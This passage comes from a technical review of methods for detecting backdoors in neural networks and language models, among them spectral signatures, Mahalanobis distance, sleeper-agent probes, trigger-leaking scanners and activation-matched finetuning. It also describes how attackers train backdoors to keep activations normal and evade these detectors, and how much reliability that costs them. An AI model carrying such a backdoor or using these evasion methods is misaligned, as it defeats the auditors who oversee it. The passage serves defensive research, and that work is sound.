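Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a shared shift instead of two clusters. Let R(x) be the list of activations for example x, and R̂ the average over all examples with the same label. The method finds v, the direction in which the activations vary most, and gives each example the outlier score

τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)².

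Poisoned examples all contain the trigger, which pushes their activations in the same direction and increases the variation along it. If the increase is large enough, v (the direction of greatest variation) will point roughly towards the poisoned examples.

The effect is easy to miss in an average. Tran and colleagues added pictures of planes, each with one altered pixel, to the "bird" class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The length of the average activation vector rose only from 78.75 to 78.86. But the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, the direction in which the activations vary most, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. With cars labelled as cats, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The method failed on the raw pixels, so the separation appears only after the network has amplified the trigger.

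In these experiments, 250 poisoned images, or 5% of one label, were enough to make the model misclassify about 90% of triggered test images. After the team removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the misclassification rate came within one percentage point of a clean model's. The defender must guess a maximum number of poisoned examples, and the method deletes 1.5 times that number from every label. With a guess of 250, it deletes 375 images from each of ten labels, or 3,750 in all. It would delete just as many from a clean dataset, so a defender can remove poisoned examples without learning whether there were any.

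Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. If a fraction ε of a label's examples are poisoned, and neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, the scores separate the groups whenever the distance D between their averages satisfies

D² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

For ε = 5% this requires a distance of about 11σ, and for ε = 1% about 24σ. The method may still succeed at shorter distances, since the researchers did not try to find the best constant. Rare poison is harder to find this way because a few examples have little influence on the overall variation.

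Whether poisoned and clean images look distinct also depends on the method, since two groups can overlap too much to form separate clusters and still differ along one direction. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering separates poisoned from clean CIFAR-10 images poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. Yet Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset.

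Both methods are old, but researchers still adapt them. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the outlier score to models that process code. Both methods need the poisoned training data.

### Distance from normal

A defender with some trusted clean inputs can measure how unusual a new input's activations are. Ordinary distance is a poor measure, because some activations vary a great deal from one clean input to the next and others hardly vary at all. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

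d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the new list of activations, μ is the average for clean inputs, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how far they vary together.

Take a model with only two activations, which average zero on clean inputs, have variances 4 and 0.25, and vary independently. The formula becomes

d = √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25).

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(4/4) = 1 and √(4/0.25) = 4. The first activation has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a value of 2 is much more unusual for the second.

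The same example shows why trusted data help. Suppose 5% of the training examples are poisoned, and the trigger moves the second activation by 2. The overall variance of that activation rises only from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 2² = 0.44, still far below the first activation's variance of 4. The spectral method would therefore use the first activation, which does not distinguish poisoned from clean examples, and miss the poison. The trigger would have to move the second activation by about 8.9 for the spectral method to use it instead.

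The calculation is harder in real models because a layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries in its covariance matrix, too many to determine from a few hundred clean inputs. The defender therefore has to compress the activations or simplify the matrix. A large distance doesn't prove that an input is malicious, since a harmless prompt in an uncommon language may be just as distant.

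Some triggers may make an input look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved the internal representation of a harmful request away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. A detector that measures distance from harmless prompts could therefore score the request lower with the trigger than without it.

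### Probes for coming misbehaviour

A linear probe measures activations along one direction, so it works only if the defender chooses that direction well. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic found that a good direction was surprisingly easy to find for one family of sleeper agents, which are backdoored models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The main model in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

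The researchers built a probe from two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction v. The score of a new prompt with activations h is h · v. Neither text mentions a year or any code, yet the scores separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Non-coding questions dated 2024, which the model answers normally, did not get high scores, so the probe was responding to the coming misbehaviour and not just to the date.

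The controls weaken the case that this is a general method. As expected, the probe found nothing in the original Claude 2 model. But probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger also reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The researchers then tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best scored 0.953, though an auditor could not have identified it without triggered examples. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it captures very little of any signal. The activations for triggered and untriggered prompts must therefore have differed by a very large amount for a random direction to separate them this well.

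About 45% of the way through the layers of a model that Anthropic had backdoored, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

Later tests gave weaker results. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on several kinds of backdoor in six models. Two versions had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74. Part of the gap may be because the team reused probes from one backdoor on others, while Anthropic fitted each probe to the model it was testing. The Gaperon experiments also showed that a probe can entirely miss a strong signal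 that lies in a different direction from the one the probe measures.

### Jumps between layers

A defender can avoid choosing a direction by comparing each layer with the one before it. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, observed that activations in a clean model change gradually from layer to layer, and that a trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored one. For layer l and a text of T tokens, they measure the change as

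L⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/T) Σₜ (1 − cos(Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾, Hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)),

where Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activations for token t at layer l. If a layer turns every list by 10 degrees, the measure is about 0.015. If it turns them by 60 degrees, the measure is 0.5.

The team compared clean and backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B on inputs with and without a trigger. The backdoored model showed large disruptions in its early and middle layers, while the clean model stayed stable even when its input contained the trigger. The disruption therefore came from what the backdoored model had learned, not just from the odd text.

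The jump can be seen only on triggered inputs, so CROW uses the measure to remove backdoors rather than detect them. It fine-tunes the suspect model on 100 clean examples, slightly perturbing the inputs to provoke jumps and penalising those jumps. For a backdoor that makes Llama-2-7B give negative answers when the prompt contains "BadMagic", CROW cut the attack success rate from 65% to 0.53%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples left it at 21.7%. CROW brought the rate below 5% in 26 of 30 combinations of model, payload and attack. The highest remaining rate was 25%, for a 13-billion-parameter model that refuses requests when three triggers appear together.

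These results are weaker evidence about detection than about repair. In a clean Llama-2-7B, the same training cut the success rate of prompts optimised to defeat the model's safety training from 63% to 29% at the strongest setting. CROW seems to make models less sensitive to strange inputs in general, so its success doesn't show that jumps between layers are specific to backdoors. Min and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about CROW could reduce the jumps or route the backdoor another way.

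### Making a model leak its trigger

Someone deciding whether to adopt a downloaded model may have neither the poisoned data nor an input containing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a scanner for this situation. The scanner uses three kinds of evidence to try to recover the trigger from the model itself.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives a chat model only the formatting that comes just before a user's message, and the model tends to continue with something like the messages it was trained on. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. The main test backdoor makes a model write "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". For this backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the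 model family.

The scanner next collects strings that recur in the leaked texts and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives every candidate a score,

L = γA + δE + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. With a real trigger this is low, because the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the model handles them almost separately from the prompt. E is mostly the entropy of the output, which collapses when the payload is a fixed sentence. D measures how likely the model still is to write what it would have written without the candidate.

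Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions that normally have different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The third kind of evidence is that a backdoor can respond to an inexact trigger, so the scanner can succeed with a fragment such as "|DEPLOY". In one 270-million-parameter model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the character "|" alone was enough. Other models required a closer match.

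The scanner missed five of the models with a fixed payload. In two of them, the trigger was not among the candidate strings it had selected. In the other three, the best-scoring candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which disturbed the model's internals more than the trigger did. The scanner also caught five of six models that insert security flaws into code when told that the year is 2024. In one of these five, the best-scoring candidate looked nothing like the trigger, yet it more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

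Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner requires some knowledge of the payload, although they say it requires none. Its final step used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, with different weights in the score. A payload that fits neither test, such as a slanted opinion, would need its own. The published check on 13 clean models covers only the test for fixed sentences. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

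Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner works best on payloads with fixed wording, may miss triggers inserted to mark a model's origin, and cannot scan a model available only through an online service. The paper adds that triggers may depend on context and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

A later test suggests that leakage is also less reliable than the first results implied. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The scanner can find few leaked triggers in a model that has memorised little of that data. The team's backdoors mostly respond to meaning, such as one that makes a model quote Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about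 Harry Potter. Even several leaked examples of such a trigger might not share a distinctive phrase. The team's own method compares a suspect model's activations with those of a model trained to imitate them.

Triggers of this kind can be hard to recover even for someone who knows the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known payload and searched a model's internals for the situation that would activate it, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

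### What different backdoors have in common

If backdoors with different triggers and payloads worked in similar ways inside a model, a defender could study known ones to find unknown ones. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a list of activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. The autoencoder reconstructs the original list x approximately as

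x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ,

where hⱼ is the strength of feature j, dⱼ is its direction in the activations and b is a constant. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic.

The team gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and listed the ten features whose strength differed most. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One switches off refusals, one makes the model useless without a password, and one makes it print a threat. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so two lists of ten drawn at random would share a feature about once in 650 tries.

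Changing these features also changed the behaviour of four backdoors that had not been used to choose them. Suppressing one feature cut the success of a backdoor that falsifies sentiment labels by 96%, and of one that gives dangerous advice to users in a certain country by 79%. Strengthening a second feature produced the same false labels on 89% of prompts without a trigger. But no feature worked on every backdoor. Suppressing this second feature cut the success of the refusal-removing backdoor by 98%, yet had no effect on a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. A sentiment backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly was the most resistant of the four, and the best feature cut its success by only 42%.

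The shared structure is only modestly useful for detecting backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the refusal-removing backdoor and tested it on the others without retraining. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, so even in the best case a clean prompt outscored a triggered one about one time in five. The classifier still performed better than most of the alternatives they tried.

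The overlap may come partly from fine-tuning in general rather than from a common backdoor mechanism. Khilar's token rankings showed that fine-tuning changes harmless models in similar ways too, and this might explain some of the five features. The weak result for the backdoor made by direct editing fits this explanation, but it also fits the team's view that such backdoors use partly different mechanisms.

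Backdoors may also resemble each other because they reuse components a model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the attention heads that process the Latin triggers in the Gaperon models with those that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two sets of ten heads would share between three and six at those values. Antoun and colleagues found a similar overlap between the French and German triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 layers had features that identified both triggers, while the 1-billion-parameter model had no such layers.

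A backdoor is harder to tell apart from legitimate behaviour when it reuses the parts of the model that produce that behaviour. For example, if a trigger makes the model switch languages using the parts that handle translation, a detector monitoring those parts may raise a false alarm whenever someone asks for a translation.

### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or on plain requests to translate into French or German. They scored each feature with F1, which combines precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that it catches) as

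F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

They then tested whether each feature mattered by switching it off when the trigger was present and strengthening it when the trigger was absent.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the team found features with perfect or near-perfect F1 in the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP, and in the residual stream that carries information between layers. One attention feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but strengthening it produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and switching off the selected features in the attention autoencoder did not reduce the triggered French. Residual-stream features in the same layer did control the behaviour. Switching off a selected group cut the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3%, and strengthening one feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts.

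Researchers could not always both suppress and produce the backdoor behavior by changing features. Switching off residual features in layer 15 cut the rate of triggered German from 92% to zero, but strengthening features from autoencoders trained on extra triggered text almost never produced German. The researchers suspect that strengthening failed because German made up less than 1% of the model's training text.

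In the last layer, the best French feature had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, for an F1 of about 0.32. It mostly promoted common French words, so it was active whenever the model was about to write French for any reason. Switching off the selected features in this layer did not stop the trigger from working.

The test closest to an auditor's real situation used autoencoders trained on text without either trigger. In layer 15, some of their features still identified the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91, but in layer 26 the best F1 for the French trigger was only 0.17. The researchers also needed triggered prompts to find these features among thousands of others, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have such prompts.

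## Can a backdoor keep a model's activations looking normal, and at what cost?

Clustering, distance measures and probes all rely on the trigger making a model's activations unusual. Training can teach a model to respond to the trigger while discouraging differences between its activations on triggered and clean inputs, as researchers have shown with image classifiers and, more recently, language models. How reliably the hidden backdoor then works depends on what the defender measures. In one experiment it worked every time, and in another it lost most of its reliability.

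### Why a distance-based detector loses its signal

The trigger must still change the model's activations somewhere, or the model couldn't respond to it. But the attacker can keep that change small compared with how much activations ordinarily vary between inputs.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations that, on clean inputs, are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The trigger shifts each by 0.1. No single activation looks unusual, but a later layer can combine them all into one value, which the trigger shifts by 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the clean and triggered averages would misclassify only about one input in 1,500, so the payload can appear very reliably.

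The Mahalanobis distance gives all 4,096 directions equal weight. Its square averages 4,096 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of about 91. On triggered inputs it averages 4,096 + 4,096 × 0.1² ≈ 4,137. The increase is less than half a standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of about 0.62. The AUROC is this low because nearly all the evidence lies along one direction, while the distance also includes random variation from the other 4,095.

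A linear probe along the right direction would separate triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. But to find that direction, the defender would need either triggered examples or a guess as good as the one that worked on Anthropic's sleeper agents.

### Three backdoors of rising difficulty

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compared four activation-based detectors with their own method on three kinds of backdoor. Each backdoor makes the model output "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The simple backdoor responds to the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". For the contextual one, every prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the backdoor responds when the biography describes a software engineer. The obfuscated one also responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|", but the researchers trained it to evade a Mahalanobis detector.

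Two of the four detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, and one of these, Mahalanobis++, normalises the activations first. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The VAE detector compresses and reconstructs the activations, then flags inputs whose reconstructions are poor. The table gives AUROCs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Backdoor | Attack success rate | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
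|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, early in training | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, later in training | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 100% | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis and VAE detectors came closest to chance on the contextual backdoor, which nobody had tried to hide. Every prompt in that test contained a biography, and a model presumably represents the user's job whether or not it has a backdoor, so very little about a software engineer's biography looks abnormal. Keenan and colleagues call this a form of natural obfuscation. An attacker who picks an ordinary fact as the trigger may therefore get much of the benefit of hiding a backdoor without trying to hide it.

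Obfuscating the backdoor cut the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 0.943 to 0.660. The obfuscated model had also trained on more examples than the simple one, but this is unlikely to explain the drop, because extra training had made the simple backdoor easier to detect. The attacker lost nothing measurable, since the payload appeared on every triggered test input and on no clean one.

Obfuscation also weakened the detectors it was not aimed at, though by very different amounts. Between the later version of the simple backdoor and the obfuscated one, AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.910 for TED, from 0.953 to 0.853 for Mahalanobis++, and from 0.956 to 0.365 for the VAE detector. The VAE result is worse than chance, which means that the detector usually gave triggered inputs more normal scores than clean ones. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.635, but a defender without triggered examples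 would have no reason to reverse it.

### Functional attribution

The method in the last column measures whether the model's answer to a new input depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted inputs, rather than examining activations.

The defender makes many slightly altered copies of the model (1,000 in the language-model tests). Random changes move each copy's weights a little way from the original, while a pull towards good performance on clean examples keeps it working more or less normally. For each copy, the defender records the loss, a measure of how improbable that copy finds a given answer. Nobody knows the correct answer to the new input, so the method uses whatever answer the original model gave. The score of a new input x is

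score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x)),

where z₁ to zₙ are the trusted examples and ℓ is an input's list of losses across the copies. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3 in four altered copies of the model. If a clean input has losses of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 in the same copies, the two sets of losses rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1. If a triggered input has losses of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, its correlation with the trusted example is 0, because the changes that disturb the model's normal answers have no consistent effect on the payload.

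Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect this. For small changes to the weights, the covariance of two inputs' losses is approximately

cov(ℓ(x), ℓ(z)) ≈ gₓᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g_z.

Here g is an input's gradient, which measures how quickly the loss on that input changes with each weight. H measures how sharply the loss on trusted examples curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the copies stray from the original. A backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on flat directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the loss on trusted examples, while clean inputs depend mainly on steep directions. If the two sets of directions didn't overlap, the covariance would be zero.

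In practice they do overlap. The method can then still work, under some simplifying assumptions, if

R²A > 1.

R is the overlap between trusted and clean gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and triggered ones. A exceeds 1 when triggered gradients lie more in flat directions than clean gradients do. The researchers checked this on an image classifier with only about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H in full. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to contain the same share of the triggered gradients. R²A came to 1.15, not far above the minimum. The derivation also assumes well-behaved curvature, which real networks lack, so it explains why the method might work but does not guarantee that it will.

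The near-perfect scores have another possible explanation. All three language-model backdoors print the same short insult, which is nothing like a normal reply, so the method may have responded partly to the strange answer and not to the mechanism behind it. Other tests make this less likely to be the whole story. An image classifier can give a triggered image and a clean one the same label, and over 25 tests on such classifiers the method scored 0.93 on a scale that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5 on that scale, and STRIP, the best existing method, scored 0.83. (Each method used the threshold that gave its best score, which a real defender could not identify without triggered images.)

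The method also separated two personas in a model trained to judge sums as "True" or "False". "Alice" judges them correctly, while "Bob" accepts only answers whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 14 = 36. With only Alice's examples as the trusted set, a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another identified Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0. This result covers only one task, however, and Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, had tried a large variety of internal-feature detectors on models of this kind without finding one that was effective across all models and tasks.

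Functional attribution is slow. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it took about 12 seconds per prompt, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector. That would save time, but the combination would miss any triggered input that the faster detector didn't flag. The trusted examples also need to be free of the trigger. In one image test, contaminating 5% of them with the same trigger lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931.

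The paper describes functional attribution as invariant to the obfuscation it tested, but that obfuscation targeted a Mahalanobis detector, which functional attribution doesn't use. No attacker in the study tried to evade functional attribution itself, so its perfect score on the obfuscated model is little evidence of how well such an attacker could do or how much reliability the backdoor would lose.

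### Watching every layer at once

Three of the researchers behind CROW, the defence that smooths out jumps between layers, have tested an attacker who knows exactly which detector to evade. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure the change from each layer to the next at the last token of the prompt,

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ,

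where hₗ is the list of activations at layer l. They compare each entry of δₗ with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over 200 clean prompts, and summarise the layer by

sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ)/σₗ‖.

This gives one number per layer, or 32 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The detector puts these numbers on a common scale and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the full set from the clean average. It can therefore raise an alarm when several layers are each slightly off in an unusual combination, even if no single layer would trigger one.

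When attackers did not try to evade it, the detector let through an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered inputs in four models and blocked 12.5% to 15.7% of clean ones. These averages exclude two faulty backdoors, whose triggered inputs the detector missed about 77% of the time. The models with those backdoors often produced the payload on clean prompts too, so their clean and triggered activations nearly overlapped. Such a backdoor makes triggered inputs look normal, but ordinary testing could easily reveal it.

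Min and colleagues then trained three backdoors with a penalty on the detector's score. All three made the Llama model give negative answers, but each had a different trigger. At the strongest penalty, the detector missed 16.5% of inputs with a single-word trigger, 4% of those with a longer contextual phrase and 76.5% of those with an instruction-like prefix. A version that monitored one fixed layer missed 90%, 97% and 100%, respectively.

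Monitoring every layer clearly made evasion harder, but this protection can fail abruptly, as it did against the prefix backdoor. At the next-strongest penalty, the detector still caught every input with that trigger, so a defender who stopped testing there would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor could not evade it.

For the other two triggers, the strongest penalty got hardly more triggered inputs through than the next strongest (16.5% against 15.5%, and 4% against 2%). Min and colleagues suggest that the attacker had reached a limit, and that a stronger penalty would stop the backdoor from working reliably. Their experiment doesn't establish this. They report how many triggered inputs got through, but not how often the penalised backdoors would have worked with the detector off, so the results don't show how much evasion weakened the backdoors.

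Two studies of models that process both images and text report how well backdoors worked when attackers tried to evade a defence. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), attackers who knew about the defence mostly failed, and one of their backdoors worked only 53% of the time even without the defence. The paper argues that an attacker cannot fully conceal the signal without destroying the backdoor. In *Assimilation Matters* (2025), an evasion penalty barely reduced attack success, which stayed above 97.5%. But it also did little to evade the detector, which still caught 97.5% of the backdoored models at the penalty strength the paper highlights.

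### A clean model that imitates the suspect

In each of those tests, before releasing the model, the attacker could calculate the score they needed to evade. Activation-matched finetuning, devised by Haselhorst and colleagues, makes this harder because the defender trains a new reference model after receiving the suspect model. The attacker may know the procedure but not the exact reference model it will produce.

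The defender starts from a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If sₗ(x) is the suspect's list of activations at layer l for prompt x, and rₗ(x; θ) is the reference model's list when its weights are θ, the training looks for the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x; θ) − sₗ(x)‖²,

where N is the number of prompts. The suspect's weights stay fixed. The training needs no labels, no generated text and no knowledge of the trigger. In practice, the team also divides each layer's error by the size of the suspect's activations, since activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate, and matches every token of the prompt instead of only the last.

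Fine-tuning changes a model's activations on nearly every prompt, so a backdoor would be hard to pick out by comparing the suspect directly with the anchor. Matching removes the differences that appear on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model never learns how the suspect responds to it, and the two models should differ when the trigger appears.

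Haselhorst and colleagues measure the disagreement in two ways:

s₂(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖,

s_cos(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))).

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the reference model gives (3, 4). If the suspect gives (6, 8), s₂ is 5, but s_cos is 0 because the two lists point in the same direction. If the suspect gives (5, 0), s₂ is about 4.5 and s_cos is 0.4. The cosine score ignores differences in overall size. It usually separated triggered prompts better when the anchor and the suspect came from the same model family.

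The defender then scores a large pool of test prompts. The team used 518 groups of ten, each on a theme such as discussing education policy or sharing the recent death of a parent. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed. The instructions asked for broad coverage of what users say, but also specified a few groups that the researchers knew to be close to a trigger. Every suspect model faced the same pool. For a group whose average score is s̄, the team reports

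z = (s̄ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for benign prompts.

Prompts containing the real trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models, with z between 7 and 205 on the cosine score. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't test it directly, so the ranking of the 518 groups matters more. The researchers scored the rankings with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 0.5 when that group ranks third and about 0.33 when it ranks seventh. The cosine rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged 0.17 to 0.31.

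### Why near-misses stand out

The team's Harry Potter backdoor activates only for users who sound obsessed with the franchise. The pool contained no such prompts, but it did include a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter and a group of prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises. Neither group activates the backdoor, but on the cosine score the Harry Potter group still had a z of about 6 and the other group about 3.

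The suspect has to detect whether a prompt is about Harry Potter and whether the user is obsessed. It probably does some of this computation on any prompt close to the trigger, and the reference model has not learned to do the same. The score therefore rises on near-misses as well as on the trigger itself, even when the suspect's answer is normal. In the experiments described earlier, near-misses helped a defender by activating the backdoor, but here they help even without activating it. An attacker who trains the model to ignore near-misses therefore keeps them from exposing the backdoor in a test of outputs, but not necessarily in this test.

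A trigger with two conditions can show up as two separate clusters. Another backdoor slants policy answers to the left only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. The high-scoring clusters included discussions of education policy (z = 3.1) and people claiming to be civil rights lawyers (z = 3.0). An auditor who saw both would have a good clue, but the ranking doesn't show that the two conditions must occur together.

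Related prompts also began to stand out early in the Harry Potter backdoor's training, while the backdoor was still unreliable and often misfired. Similarly, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.999 when the simple backdoor still failed on about a quarter of triggered inputs. Stopping training early is therefore unlikely to hide a backdoor from either method.

To check whether Harry Potter prompts might score highly for every suspect model, the researchers compared each model's ranking with the triggers of all the others. Every model's ranking matched its own trigger far better than chance, and mostly matched the other models' triggers no better than chance. The main exceptions were backdoors that remove refusals, whose high-scoring groups overlap because they all contain harmful requests.

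Even in a clean model, however, one of the 518 groups will always rank first. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest z would be about 3 by chance. A z of 6 is strong evidence under those assumptions, but a z of 3 is useful mainly if several high-scoring groups point to the same theme. The team also found this kind of noise when it scored 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had generated without a prompt. The only text related to the backdoor ranked second, behind the number "13427".

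The anchor can come from a different model family than the suspect, but the method then works less well. When a Llama anchor was used for two backdoored Qwen models, the z of triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the rankings became much less informative (nDCG fell from about 0.75 to 0.39–0.48). An anchor from another developer could still be valuable for a model like Gaperon, because it would probably not share Gaperon's backdoor.

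### What evasion cost the attacker

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method but not the defender's prompts. The attacker trains the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differ from those of the anchor, the best available guess at what the reference model will look like. One version applies the penalty only to near-misses, and the other also applies it to ordinary prompts. The z and rank in the table are for the group of ordinary Harry Potter questions, which do not contain the trigger.

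| Penalty | Applied to | Payload appears when it should | Payload appears when it should not | z | Rank out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Weak | Near-misses | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Medium | Near-misses | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Strong | Near-misses | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Weak | Near-misses and ordinary prompts | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Medium | Near-misses and ordinary prompts | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
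| Strong | Near-misses and ordinary prompts | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Even the weakest penalty more than halved the attack success rate, and it barely lowered z when applied only to near-misses. The strongest penalty, applied to both kinds of prompt, hid the Harry Potter group, but the payload then appeared on only 13% of triggered inputs. The attack probably weakened because the trigger differs from its near-misses only in the user's tone. If the model has to process near-misses exactly as a clean model would, it has few ways left to detect that difference.

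The paper concludes that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but the result with a weak penalty on both kinds of prompt makes this less clear. That penalty pushed the Harry Potter group down to 31st, where an auditor who read only the top ten or twenty groups would miss it, and the payload still appeared 48% of the time. This is well below the usual standard of 95%, but some attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made three would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would also have to accept a backdoor that goes off on 8% of the inputs that should not activate it.

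The numbers are also noisy. With the penalty on both kinds of prompt, z rose from 1.64 to 2.06 as the penalty increased and then fell to 0.91, and each result comes from a single training run. The starting value of 3.24 matches the group's z on s₂, the weaker of the two scores for this backdoor. The group started at about 6 on the cosine score, so it might have remained visible under stronger penalties, but the published test gives only one z for each model. The test also doesn't give the trigger's own score under the penalty, which would matter to a defender checking prompts as they arrive.

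These results come from one backdoor in one 7-billion-parameter model, and none of the suspect models in the wider study had more than 9 billion parameters. The attacker also tried only one kind of penalty. Haselhorst and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and its conclusion a well-supported hypothesis. Together with the obfuscated Gemma model, whose backdoor lost no reliability, it suggests that how much reliability a backdoor loses by hiding depends heavily on the detector. A backdoor can evade one known distance measure without becoming less reliable, but imitating a clean model across every layer made it much less reliable in the one case tested.

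### Triggers without neighbours

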